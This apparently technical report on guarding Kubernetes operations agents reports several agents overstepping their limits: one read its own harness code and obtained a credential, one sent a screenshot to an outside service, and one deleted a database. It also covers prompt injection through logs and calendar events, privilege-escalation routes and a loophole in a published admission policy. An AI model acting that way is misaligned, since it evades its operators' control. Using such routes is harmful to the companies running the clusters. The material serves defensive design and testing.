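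The combination depends on all the tools in a session, so a company can't check the rule one server at a time. The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event. The attack needed only an agent with a calendar server, which looks harmless by itself, and a tool for running code.

Incident response tends to combine all three. The agent reads logs that strangers can write to, has access to production data and controls, and is meant to change something. An outsider can also choose when the agent runs by causing the errors that trigger it. Careful supervision is hardest during a real incident, when engineers are in a hurry.

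Removing the agent's ability to make changes is the easiest way to comply, but the agent must also be unable to send data out. In one of Microsoft's tests, an agent that couldn't read images uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the screenshot was test data, but the same route would have worked for customer data. A read-only agent still needs a network rule that blocks unapproved destinations.

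Having one agent read the logs and another make the repair achieves little if the first passes its report to the second, because the report can contain the attacker's false cause and fix. Limiting the first agent to choosing from a short list of repairs and targets works better. The attacker may still trigger a needless restart, but can't get new software installed.

The rule is a useful guide to attacks but doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as the PocketOS agent deleting a database without any hostile input. Narasimha also reports no measurements of how well the proposed controls work on Kubernetes. Evidence for letting agents make changes is limited in general. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), found the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for changes to live systems.

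### Tests to require before write access

A company should run these tests in its copy of production.

| Test | Result to require | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless marker through every public input and ticket form, then search everything the agent can read | A complete list of the fields outsiders can fill | Log lines added by the next release |
| Plant orders, false fixes and purely false facts, each with a matching alert | No harmful action and no harmful proposal | Attacks that nobody thought of |
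| Include reports of old incidents with the commands engineers ran | The agent repeats none of them without a current reason | Bad repairs the agent invents itself |
| Give a tester the agent's tools and credentials and ask for as much damage as possible | Every forbidden action fails | Harmful uses of permitted actions |
| Try to send a marker to an outside address | Nothing arrives | Leaks through permitted channels, such as tickets |
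| Add a tool and change a description after approval | The agent's software refuses to connect | New code behind an unchanged description |

The planted texts should look like the company's own logs and runbooks, because in Shah's tests models that resisted blatant attacks often followed ones that cited an official-looking procedure. Harmful proposals must count as failures even if an approver would have rejected them, because otherwise the result depends on how alert the approver was that day.

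Putting a tester in the agent's place is the most valuable of these tests. Narasimha argues that every control should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, and this test checks that. The result doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid when the vendor changes the model, as long as the tools and permissions stay the same.

The planted-text test gives much weaker assurance. An agent that passes all 300 trials may still fall for one attack in 100. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 varied attempts, which might take a few minutes to send, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also watch how the service responds and adjust, which a test with attacks fixed in advance doesn't cover.

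## Identity and scoped permissions

A tester who takes over an agent's tools and credentials can do whatever the agent's permissions allow, so those permissions determine the worst case. Suppose a company wants an agent only to restart and scale deployments in one namespace, `shop`. Kubernetes has no permission for exactly that, so the company has to combine an identity, a role and an admission policy, each of which is easy to get slightly wrong.

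### An identity of its own

Programs identify themselves to Kubernetes with service accounts. The shop agent calls the cluster through an MCP server, so the MCP server needs the account. In this example, the account is `shop-repair` in the `agent-tools` namespace. Every request then reaches the API server as `system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:shop-repair`, so the company can write rules for this agent alone and find its requests in the log.

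Each agent needs a distinct identity and gets access only on demand. Google forbids agents from running with their developers' standing credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that one bad prompt could otherwise bring down Google's serving systems worldwide.

Narasimha recommends a separate account for every agent and every kind of MCP server, and advises against using the `default` account, which Kubernetes assigns to any pod that doesn't specify another. If the shop agent shared a server with an agent that manages databases, both would have the same permissions, and the API server's log wouldn't show which agent had deleted something.

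The account proves its identity with a token. Kubernetes can issue tokens that expire, often after an hour, and that only one named recipient will accept. The Railway token that Crane's agent found in an unrelated file still worked, but a one-hour token would probably have expired by then. Naming the recipient limits where a stolen token can be used. If the MCP server also logs in to a monitoring service, it can use a second token that only that service accepts, so anyone who steals that token can't use it on the cluster. Pods that never call the Kubernetes API should have no token. Kubernetes gives them one by default, so somebody has to turn that off.

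An agent that also changes cloud resources needs a cloud identity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can exchange a service account's token for short-lived cloud credentials, so nobody has to keep a permanent key in a file. Narasimha wants the platform team to own the link between the service account and the cloud identity, because an agent that can edit its own namespace might otherwise change the link and widen its cloud permissions. The shop agent should not get a cloud identity because it doesn't need one.

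### The role

Kubernetes has no permission verb for restarting a deployment. `kubectl rollout restart` sends a `patch` request that writes a timestamp into the deployment's template, and the controller then replaces the pods. To run this command, the agent needs `patch` permission on deployments. That permission covers everything in a deployment, including the program image, the start command and the memory limit. Someone who took over the agent could use it to run their own program in `shop`.

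Eviction is a narrower way to restart. It removes one pod, and the controller starts a replacement from the unchanged template. This role uses it:

```yaml
kind: Role
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
metadata:
  name: shop-repair
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/eviction"]
  verbs: ["create"]
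- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

Eviction can disrupt a service more than a rollout restart, because it removes the old pod first, while a rollout restart can start new pods before it stops the old ones. Evictions respect disruption budgets, which are rules on how many pods of a service must stay up, but only if somebody has written one. A budget can also block the eviction of a broken pod when too few others are healthy, unless its settings allow the eviction.

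The role has no effect until a second object, a role binding, attaches it to `shop-repair`. Kubernetes rules can only add permissions, so a forgotten binding elsewhere can widen the agent's access without any change to this file. Running `kubectl auth can-i --list` with the agent's account name shows the permissions from every binding, so its output is better evidence of the agent's access than the role.

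A rule in a role names verbs and kinds of object. It can also name particular objects, so the company could let the agent scale `checkout` and `cart` but not `payments`. A rule can't refer to what a request contains. The last rule above therefore lets the agent set the number of pods to any value, and RBAC can't express "scale, but never to zero". RBAC Atlas' *Update Deployment Scale (Resource Abuse/DoS)*, an entry in a catalogue of risky permissions, rates this permission high risk for scaling up as well as down, because a very large number of pods can exhaust the cluster.

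### Small permissions that lead to larger ones

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* tells administrators to understand where an account could use one permission to gain others (privilege escalation). Several permissions that allow this look harmless in a role, and an agent's builder may ask for them to make diagnosis easier.

| Permission | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Read Secrets | Every password and key in the namespace (`list` returns the contents as well as the names) |
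| Run commands in pods | Everything the program in the pod can reach, such as its database |
| Create pods | Any Secret and any service account in the namespace |
| Issue tokens for service accounts | Another account's permissions |
| Edit roles with the `escalate` verb, or attach them with `bind` | Permissions the agent was never given |
| Impersonate users | The permissions of anyone the agent may name |
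| Create persistent volumes | Files on the machine underneath |
| Create certificate signing requests | A login in another name, if the agent can also get the request approved |

Narasimha excludes Secrets, commands in pods, token requests and all RBAC objects from agents' roles. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* warns about `escalate`, `bind`, persistent volumes and certificate requests, and refers readers to the Kubernetes list for the rest. Kubernetes makes editing roles a little less dangerous by stopping an account from writing a role with permissions the account doesn't have, but the `escalate` verb removes that protection.

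Creating pods is the least obvious of these. Learnk8s (2023), a Kubernetes training company, explains that RBAC controls who may create a pod but not what goes into its definition. The pod can mount a Secret the agent isn't allowed to read, or run under a service account with wider permissions. Deployments and jobs contain pod templates, so permission to create or edit them has the same effect. This is another reason to keep `patch` on deployments out of the shop agent's role. Kubernetes's built-in "restricted" standard blocks pods with special privileges or access to the machine's files, but it doesn't stop a pod from mounting a Secret.

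### Testing a published admission policy

Rules about a request's content need an admission policy. The API server evaluates the policy's short expression on each matching request that RBAC has already allowed. This feature has been stable since Kubernetes 1.30, according to Kubernetes' design record, *KEP-3488* (2022).

Narasimha publishes a policy that seems to suit the shop agent. It applies to deployments and stateful sets (the equivalent of deployments for programs that keep data). It stops agents from changing these in the control plane's namespaces or the agents' own, from deleting them anywhere, and from scaling them to zero. The API server enforces the policy, so it should hold even if an attacker steals the agent's token and calls the cluster directly. Narasimha calls the paper's policies illustrative, but a company in a hurry may well copy one.

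The policy would have no effect on the shop agent, because it applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace and `shop-repair` is in `agent-tools`. Narasimha's own architecture has the same mismatch, since the agents have no access to the Kubernetes API and MCP servers in a separate namespace hold the credentials. Narasimha writes that the policy should cover the servers' identities too, but the printed condition omits them. Nothing would alert the company, because a policy that never matches a request looks the same from outside as one that nobody has violated.

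Even if the company corrects the namespace, the rule against scaling to zero still fails for `kubectl scale`. That command sends the API server a small object called Scale, which contains the desired number of pods, or replicas, rather than the deployment itself. In the Kubernetes API definition (release 0.24.2), that number is a plain integer marked `omitempty`, so the encoded object leaves the field out when its value is zero. Narasimha's rule accepts a request if the replica count is missing or greater than zero, so it accepts a request for zero pods.

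Two other Kubernetes sources support this reading. *Scale*, the current reference page, marks the count as required in an object's status but not in a request. *conversion.go* shows that admission checks receive the object after conversion to its versioned form, in which the field disappears. Because this conclusion comes from code and documentation, a company should still confirm it on its own version of Kubernetes by sending one scale request for zero pods under the agent's account.

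The rule works if someone edits the deployment itself, because a deployment's definition keeps a zero. The policy therefore blocks a route that the shop agent's role has already closed and leaves open the one the agent actually has. The repair is to accept a request only if the count is present and greater than zero:

`has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0`

Deployments pass this test normally, because the API server fills in a replica count of 1 when a request leaves it out. Deletions need the separate exemption that Narasimha's rule already has. A simpler rule that only compared the count with zero would probably have been safe, because the missing field would have caused an error and the policy rejects any request it can't evaluate.

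In one of the paper's attack scenarios, a planted log line contains an instruction to scale `checkout` to zero. Narasimha writes that the attack would have to defeat three independent controls, the last of which is the admission policy. As printed, that policy would allow the request, so the gateway in front of the MCP servers would have to block it.

#### What the policy leaves out

The policy covers only deployments, stateful sets and the scale requests for both. An agent with a broader role than `shop-repair` could change many other things without triggering it:

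- pods themselves, including evicting them and running commands in them
- daemon sets, replica sets, jobs and scheduled jobs, which also run pods
- autoscalers, which set the number of pods automatically
- services, ingresses and network policies, which direct or block traffic
- ConfigMaps and Secrets, from which programs read their settings
- storage claims, and with them the data
- disruption budgets and quotas
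- roles and role bindings
- whole namespaces, whose deletion removes every deployment inside
- custom objects that other software has added to the cluster

Kubernetes' *KEP-2021* describes a feature that lets autoscalers scale a service to zero. An agent could change an autoscaler's settings to allow zero, and a controller using a different account could then scale the service down. Similarly, when an agent deletes a namespace, a controller deletes its contents.

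Even for deployments, the policy sets no upper limit on the number of pods and doesn't restrict changes to the program image. Most of these gaps don't matter for the shop agent, because its role doesn't permit those requests anyway. They would matter if somebody added a verb to the role and relied on the policy to catch mistakes.

#### Policies need their own tests

Narasimha at least included scale requests, which other policy writers have missed. Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource*, an open engineering ticket, reports that two policies protecting groups of machines don't apply when someone uses `kubectl scale`. Machines may be added or removed before a controller reverses the change. In Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale*, a customer had the same problem with a different policy tool. The introductory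 example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* limits deployments to five replicas but matches only deployments, so a request to scale one to 50 would also get past it. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale*, a sample policy for another tool, covers both cases, with separate rules for creating a deployment and for scaling one.

These policies all look right because their errors come from how Kubernetes encodes and routes requests, which few reviewers would know from memory. In its ticket, Red Hat asks for an automated test that sends a real scale request and checks that it is rejected. Every rule about an agent should have a test like this.

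For the shop agent, the tests would send each forbidden request and check that the API server rejects it, then send each permitted request and check that it succeeds. They have to use the agent's real account, or they will miss mistakes such as a wrong namespace. They also have to try every way of making the change. Kubernetes can run a request through its admission policies without saving the result, so most of the tests can run safely on the production cluster. The company should repeat the tests after every Kubernetes upgrade and edit to the role.

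### Borrowing a shared agent's authority

So far the API server has checked only what the agent may do. Suppose the shop agent is in a chat channel with 60 members, and a contractor who can only read logs asks it to scale `checkout` down to one pod. The agent has that permission, so the API server accepts the request, although it would have refused the contractor. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This can happen through an ordinary request, without any planted text to trick the agent.

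The remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking may take it. In the notation of sets, that is an intersection:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

| Who asks the shop agent | What that person may do | What the agent may do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Read logs in `shop` | Read logs in `shop` |
| Developer on the shop team | Change anything in `shop` | Read, restart and scale in `shop` |
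| Developer on another team | Change anything in `search` | Nothing |
| Cluster administrator | Anything | Read, restart and scale in `shop` |

Narasimha describes two ways to carry the user's authority with the request. In the first, a gateway exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the MCP server checks both. In the second, the agent uses Kubernetes impersonation to send the request in the user's name. RBAC then applies the user's permissions, and the audit log records both identities.

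Impersonation alone doesn't restrict an agent to actions that both it and the user are allowed to take. When the agent impersonates an administrator, the API server checks the administrator's permissions and ignores the limits in the agent's role. An admission policy that looks for the agent's account name doesn't match, because the request carries the administrator's name. A company that uses impersonation has to enforce the agent's limits somewhere else, such as the gateway. Alternatively, the MCP server can check with the API server whether the user may take the action and, if so, take it under its own account. This applies both sets of permissions and keeps the agent's admission policies in force, but the MCP server has to log the user's name itself.

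When an alert, rather than a user, starts the agent, Narasimha gives the alert its own identity. The company must decide what that identity may do, and should allow very little because outsiders can trigger alerts by causing errors.

Intersection also doesn't protect an administrator's session from text written by someone else. Microsoft points out that a low-privilege user can put something in a shared agent's memory that later influences a more privileged session. Every request in that session passes the check because the administrator has the permission. Limiting who can write to the agent's memory requires a separate control.

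### Microsoft's redesign of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of rebuilding a commercial operations agent around these problems. In the first design, the control program, which Microsoft calls the harness, was on the same machine as the model's own code, the tools and the credentials. The harness runs the agent's loop, enforces policy and fetches credentials. Because the agent could read its source code, it rebuilt the login process and obtained a credential for itself. This was one of the failures that led to the redesign.

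#### Isolated execution

The control program now runs separately from anything the model can access. The code the model writes and the tools it calls run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Inside it, the agent can freely install packages, read files and start programs. The policy and credential systems are outside the microVM, which can connect only to external addresses that Microsoft's rules allow.

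Microsoft chose microVMs over containers, which Kubernetes normally uses to run programs, because containers on one machine share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the agent's code escape. Companies that build their own agents can get similar isolation, with more work on some clouds than others. Narasimha reports that Google's Kubernetes service has a managed sandbox for agents and Microsoft's can run each pod in a light virtual machine, while Amazon's customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves. The shop agent can avoid the risk of escaping code, since it doesn't need to run code of its own for restarting and scaling.

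#### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

Isolation alone would leave the agent's credentials inside the microVM, next to whatever code the model had written. Microsoft therefore gives the tools in the microVM a placeholder called a handle. When `git` or `kubectl` looks up a credential in the usual way, it receives the handle and sends it with its request. A proxy outside the microVM checks the handle, replaces it with a real short-lived credential and forwards the request.

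Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for pushing a change to one code repository doesn't work for another repository on the same site, and it gives no administrator rights over the first. Blocking unknown addresses can't provide this protection, because the agent has to be able to reach GitHub, and a thief could use a stolen GitHub credential there.

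The real credential never enters the microVM, so an attacker can't use planted text to make the agent reveal it. A tool's output can still contain secrets, for example when the agent reads a settings file with a password in it. Microsoft is testing software that removes such secrets before the output reaches the model, so far only internally. The proxy becomes a more valuable target, since it can obtain every credential the agent uses.

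#### Roles that decide which tools exist

Microsoft addresses the confused deputy problem by building a different environment for each caller. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared memory or settings. Operators manage the shared memory and settings, and administrators approve or delegate high-privilege actions. The caller's role determines which tools and MCP servers the agent has in that session, which systems it can reach, which memories it can read or write, and which credentials the proxy supplies.

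This is stronger than checking each call, because the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. It also takes more work, because somebody has to assign every tool and memory to a role. Under Microsoft's governing rule, the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it.

Microsoft writes in the same account that every change now waits for human approval, which is inconsistent with the Autonomous mode in its product documentation. Customers should check which applies to their own agent.

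#### The gaps Microsoft admits

Microsoft gives no test results for the new design, but it reports two gaps that it says it has closed. One was the MCP server that could expand its tools after approval. The other was that an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another execution channel. Microsoft is still developing software to score the risk of each action, which it calls the least settled part of the design.

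The bypass is an example of a general problem that also affects the shop agent. If the company wants to guarantee that the agent can never leave `checkout` without enough working pods, blocking one command isn't enough, because several requests have the same effect.

| Route | What stops the shop agent |
|---|---|
| Send a scale request for zero pods | The corrected admission policy |
| Edit the count in the deployment | The role, which lacks `patch` on deployments |
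| Point the deployment at a broken image | The same |
| Delete the deployment | The role |
| Change the autoscaler's settings | The role |
| Evict every pod at once | A disruption budget, if one exists |
| Scale from 40 pods to one at peak traffic | Nothing |

Microsoft now asks in its reviews whether the agent can achieve the same effect through another tool or path. A company can answer this for its own agent by starting from the outages it fears most and listing every request that would cause each one. The narrow role blocks four of the seven routes here without any policy, so it makes sense to remove verbs from the role first and then write admission rules for the remaining routes.

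### Wrong actions within the rules

The request in the last row of the table would take the shop down even though it follows every rule in this example. The agent has its own identity, its role allows scaling, the requested replica count of one is greater than zero, and the developer who asked is also allowed to scale `checkout`.

The company could tighten the policy with an admission rule that rejects any request to cut the pod count by more than half. The agent could still go from 40 pods to 20, then to 10, and reach one pod in a few more requests. A fixed minimum of 15 would prevent that, but it would be wasteful at night and perhaps too low during a sale. The right number depends on traffic, and neither the role nor the admission policy includes traffic data.

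Narasimha concedes that policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't ensure that a permitted action is wise. In one of Narasimha's examples, an agent keeps restarting a deployment whose failures come from a database it depends on, and each permitted restart makes the incident worse. Microsoft's agent likewise had the authority to deallocate the virtual machine in its incident but lacked current evidence that doing so was safe.

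Permissions are still the easiest safeguard to inspect, because a company can list and test them in an afternoon. They limit the shop agent's possible damage to too many restarts or the wrong number of pods, all in one namespace. Preventing those errors requires checking each proposed change against the system's current state.

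## Automatic checks on each proposed change

To check each change against current data, a company can take write access away from the agent. The agent instead submits a structured request to an execution gateway, a separate program that checks the request and is the only one with the credentials to carry it out. This works only if the agent has no other way to make the same change.

### One request from proposal to execution

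Suppose disk errors appear on one of a cluster's eight machines, which Kubernetes calls nodes, and an operations agent wants to remove it for maintenance. Engineers call this draining a node. Kubernetes stops placing new pods there and evicts the existing ones, and controllers start replacements on other nodes. With kubectl, this takes one command. With a gateway, the agent submits something like this:

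```json
{
  "action": "drain_node",
  "environment": "production",
  "node": "node-6",
  "node_uid": "7c1e0b52",
  "incident": "INC-2291",
  "reason": "disk read errors",
  "expires": "14:12"
}
```

The gateway first checks the request against the schema. Every field must be present and of the right type, and the action must be on a list of allowed actions, so the gateway rejects a shell command in the action field. It then looks up the target in its own inventory. If the agent wrote "staging" but node-6 belongs to production, the gateway rejects the request. It also checks the identifier, because someone may have replaced the machine and given the new one the same name.

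Next, the gateway itself queries the monitoring system for disk errors, because the agent's figure may be old or invented. If the monitoring system doesn't respond, the gateway stops the request.

To check spare capacity, the gateway has to place the pods one by one, as the Kubernetes scheduler would, because enough total capacity doesn't guarantee that every pod will fit on a node. Suppose the pods on node-6 request 11 processor cores in total, and the other seven nodes have two free cores each, or 14 altogether. A pod that requests three cores still fits on none of them.

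The check also reads the disruption budgets before the drain starts. If the `cart` service has three pods, must keep two running, and has already lost one, Kubernetes will refuse to evict another, and the drain will stall with the node only partly emptied.

A second agent may ask to drain node-3 at the same moment. Each request passes the capacity check on its own, but both need the same free cores. The gateway therefore has to reserve the capacity for one drain and hold the other until the first finishes.

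After a dry run, the gateway repeats the checks on evidence and capacity, since minutes may have passed if a person had to approve the change. Then it uses its own credentials to drain the node, a few pods at a time.

Checks that consider each request alone still let an agent halve a deployment repeatedly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine that keeps a record of each task and checks every proposed step against it. The engine can let a step proceed, or pause it to give the agent a hint or ask a person. A gateway with this record could allow one drain per incident and send the next to an engineer.

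### Google's gateway

Google's internal agents work through a gateway of this kind, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the Actuation Agent. An agent sees a filtered registry of permitted actions, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers or adding capacity. The agent submits one of these actions to the gateway for evaluation, and the gateway fills in the parameters and produces a concrete plan.

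Before the plan runs, the gateway does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress. If the action moves traffic, the gateway also checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and enforces a company-wide limit on how often traffic can be moved. These rules apply to people as well as agents.

Even when an agent has permission to act alone, the gateway holds an action until an engineer approves it if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal. Google's risk evaluation accounts for deployments under way, other active incidents, the time of day and how much of its error budget the service has used.

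This is a sensible design, but Google has published no figures on how many requests the gateway rejects or how many harmful ones get through. The open-incident check prevents an agent from making changes for no reason, but outsiders can trigger incidents, and an open incident doesn't make a particular repair the right one.

### ARBITER's four actions

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026), published in July, describes a gateway for Kubernetes and reports test results. Its planner, which can be a set of rules or a language model, may choose from only four actions.

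| Action | Limit per request |
|---|---|
| Add pods to a deployment | One pod |
| Raise a program's processor allowance | 0.1 of a core |
| Evict a pod | One pod |
| Return to the earlier program version | No added capacity |

A validator checks the schema, the action, a list of forbidden targets, the limit and the planner's stated confidence. Just before execution, further gates check the namespace's quota, disruption budgets, maintenance hours and the number of repairs already running. When request traces point to a slow service further down the chain, a language model may add pods or processor time only to that service, not to the one where users noticed the delay.

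The live tests ran on a four-node cluster. In ten runs, Habibi and Leon-Garcia deployed a faulty version of a web server, and ARBITER's rule-based planner restored the old version every time, about 80 seconds after the fault began. Kubernetes's standard autoscaler either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing. For a fault in a downstream service, the rule-based planner and Claude Sonnet each chose the right service in all five runs, but users still waited longest in the Sonnet runs. In the median Sonnet run, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.39 seconds, compared with 3.12 seconds for the autoscaler.

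A safe repair may also achieve nothing. In five runs with an overloaded node, ARBITER waited for a spare pod to be ready and then evicted one pod, as designed. The service handled 561 requests a second, fewer than the 620 it handled with the autoscaler alone.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER's safety by sending it 11 bad proposals, and it rejected all of them. They included deleting a namespace, running commands in a pod, asking for 99 pods and sending an empty request. These are easy cases because each one is malformed, not on the list of allowed actions or over a limit. The test didn't include any permitted action that would have been wrong in the circumstances, which is the kind of mistake that can still happen with narrow permissions.

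The validator also processed 78 recorded proposals from language models and allowed all but one, which asked for three pods. Passing the validator is only weak evidence that the other 77 were good ideas. Some models had named the wrong namespace, which did no harm because ARBITER ignores that field and uses its own setting. This is good practice for any gateway, because the less it takes from the model, the fewer errors it has to catch. All the live runs required approval, but the test program gave it automatically, so the results don't show what a human approver would have added.

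### What a Kubernetes dry run covers

Google requires every system that its agents can change to support a dry run, so that agents, safety software and reviewers can predict the outcome and the blast radius. The dry run built into Kubernetes is much more modest. The API server handles the request almost as if it were real. It checks the sender's permissions, fills in default values, validates the fields and applies the admission policies, then returns the resulting object without saving it. (kubectl also has a client-side dry run, which skips most of this. A gateway should use the server-side one.)

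A server-side dry run catches misspelled fields, forbidden settings and missing permissions. It also reveals edits that other software would make before the object is saved, such as when a company's admission tools add an extra program to every pod. A gateway can compare the returned object with the current one and reject the request if anything has changed besides the field the agent named.

The API server saves nothing during a dry run, so no controller reacts. The dry run therefore doesn't test whether the new program version exists, whether it starts, or whether any node has room for it. A dry run that lowers a memory limit from 512 to 256 megabytes succeeds even if the program needs 300. A dry run that reduces `checkout` to one pod at peak traffic also succeeds, unless an admission policy forbids it.

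Draining a node shows the limit of dry runs. Suppose node-6 runs two `cart` pods and the disruption budget allows one eviction at a time. A dry run of each eviction succeeds, because the first dry run doesn't use up the budget. In the real drain, Kubernetes blocks the second eviction until a replacement for the first pod is running. The gateway has to predict this itself, along with the effect on load. For unfamiliar changes, the only good test is to try them on a copy of production.

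### Changes through a configuration repository

Some companies already check infrastructure changes through GitOps. They keep the cluster's configuration files in a Git repository, and a controller such as Argo CD or Flux applies whatever the main branch contains. An agent in such a company needs no write access to the cluster. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the files, and someone merges it. HelixML moved its agent to this arrangement after losing its CI system.

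The pull request adds a line-by-line comparison, automated tests, a second person's review and a permanent record of who approved each change. The edit is usually easy to revert. But the reviewer still sees only text, so a change from 40 to 1 looks as routine as a change from 40 to 41.

The main drawback is delay. If the tests take five minutes, the reviewer takes ten and the controller checks the repository every three, a fix can take 18 minutes to reach the cluster. That is fine for a memory limit that needs raising by next week, but it is a poor way to withdraw a broken release while customers' orders are failing. Some repairs, such as evicting a pod, can't be made this way because they don't change the files in the repository.

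A company may therefore want both routes, with a few emergency actions going through a gateway, but it then has to keep them consistent. If an agent directly scales `checkout` from 10 pods to 20 while the repository still specifies 10, a controller set to correct such differences will remove the extra pods, possibly in the middle of the incident.

The arrangement protects production only while the agent can't merge its own pull requests. If it can, it has, in effect, all of the controller's permissions, which often cover the whole cluster. Merging automatically when the tests pass has the same result, as does letting a second bot approve the agent's pull requests. The API server receives the changes from the controller's account, not the agent's, so admission policies written for the agent no longer apply. If the controller is set to remove whatever the repository no longer lists, deleting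 a file may delete the running service.

The company should require a person to approve the agent's pull requests and stop the agent from editing that requirement or the test scripts. It should also check whether the test system runs code from unreviewed pull requests with production credentials, because if it does, an agent that can open a pull request already has write access.

### Rules or a second model

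Most checks so far are deterministic rules, which give the same answer each time and can be tested in advance. The simplest rules depend only on the type of action. Narasimha's gateway, for example, holds every rollout restart in a production namespace until an engineer approves that exact call. Such a rule is easy to audit, but it requires the same approval for restarting a little-used dashboard as for restarting the payment system.

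Microsoft is developing risk-scoring software for Azure SRE Agent that works separately from the agent's reasoning and scores each action on the operation, the target and the evidence. Restarting is less risky than deallocating, and changing a disposable test machine is less risky than changing one that other services depend on. The evidence has to be current and come from more than one source. Low-risk actions would run unattended, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft has published no results.

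Rules can make these distinctions too, if they are given the data. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway that adds dependency and traffic data to each request before applying written rules. One sample rule stops an agent from changing a record that a person edited within the past hour, unless the agent has a high trust score. After approval, the gateway issues a short-lived credential that covers only the approved action and resource.

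OpenKedge was tested on two simulated cloud incidents. In one, an agent tried to delete a server it had identified as unused, although other systems depended on it. In the other, an agent tried to shrink a cluster during peak traffic. OpenKedge blocked both changes, and in a separate load test its rules took an average of 11 milliseconds per request. These two simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would. People also have to write every rule by hand, and no rule can detect a dependency that nobody recorded.

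A language model can flag problems that no rule covers. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent frees disk space by emptying a folder called "active", which holds a database's only restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission, but a reviewer who reads the surrounding information might still object. The paper's system sends each proposed change to a panel of two to seven models, depending on the risk. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, and some can veto the change.

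He and Yu tested the panel on changes to Kubernetes, databases and access rules. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each judged five times.

| Who judged the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
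| The mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two of 600 unsafe proposals, and the median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. These results may not hold in production, because all the cases came from templates and He and Yu tuned the panel's weights on cases from the same collection. The main results also exclude the ambiguous cases, in which some evidence was missing, as it was when Microsoft's agent deallocated the virtual machine.

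The comparisons are also uneven. The fixed rules used only the structured request, not the state of the system. He and Yu produced the correct answers by applying rules to that state, so rules with the same information could have scored far better than 34.7%. The panel of copies used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel had access to stronger ones, so some of the difference is probably due to better models rather than diversity. Nobody tested a single strong model reviewing another model's proposal, which is what most companies would try first.

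Until someone does, the safest way to use a second model is to let it only add caution. It can send a change to a person or request more evidence, but it can't approve anything that a rule has rejected. An attacker who fools the second model with planted text then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allow.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated members whose errors always coincided, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.1% when the errors were unrelated. Some overlap in errors is likely even between model families. The nine model judges, for example, were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Letting models discuss the case first tends to increase the overlap, because they adopt one another's reasoning.

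*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), which describes a system called PIEQ, argues that the same faulty data would mislead even five models with nothing in common. Suppose a database has one primary server, which accepts writes, and two replicas, and the primary stops answering queries. If the primary has crashed, promoting a replica restores service. But if a network fault has cut it off from the monitoring system while it continues to accept writes, promoting a replica would leave two primaries with conflicting data. Five models that read the same failed query can all conclude that the primary crashed, but their agreement rests on a single observation.

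PIEQ counts independent sources of data rather than models. For the database, the sources could be the query, a separate management connection to the hardware and the store that records which server is primary. A model must submit its argument as a chain of written rules that starts from signed observations, and a deterministic program checks every link. A valid chain can reach a false conclusion only if at least one of its observations is false, so if *k* valid chains that share no source reach the same false conclusion, at least *k* sources must be wrong. A company that assumes at most two sources will fail together can therefore accept a conclusion supported by three chains that share no source.

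PIEQ then checks for other explanations of the symptoms. It rules out a listed explanation only if enough independent sources contradict it, and allows a change only if the change is safe under every explanation that remains. If no change qualifies, it takes another read-only measurement or calls a person.

An early version of PIEQ approved no unsafe changes in 40 test incidents, but it also blocked all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead. Five models that debated and voted approved three unsafe changes on the same incidents. After a redesign, He and Yu ran PIEQ with live models on 36 new incidents, five times in each of three configurations. It approved no unsafe changes in the 465 runs where its assumptions held, but it approved 47 in the 75 runs where the researchers had deliberately broken an assumption, for example with a wrong rule or a sensor assigned to the wrong source.

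The zero is close to what the design guarantees if its rules are correct and its list of explanations is complete. The 47 matter more to a company deciding whether to rely on such a system, because its own rules will contain mistakes. He and Yu also wrote and labelled all the incidents. On a real PostgreSQL cluster, a promotion supervised by PIEQ took 57 to 67 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for the database's own automatic failover. PIEQ's checks take less than a millisecond in software tests, and nearly all the remaining time is probably spent running the models.

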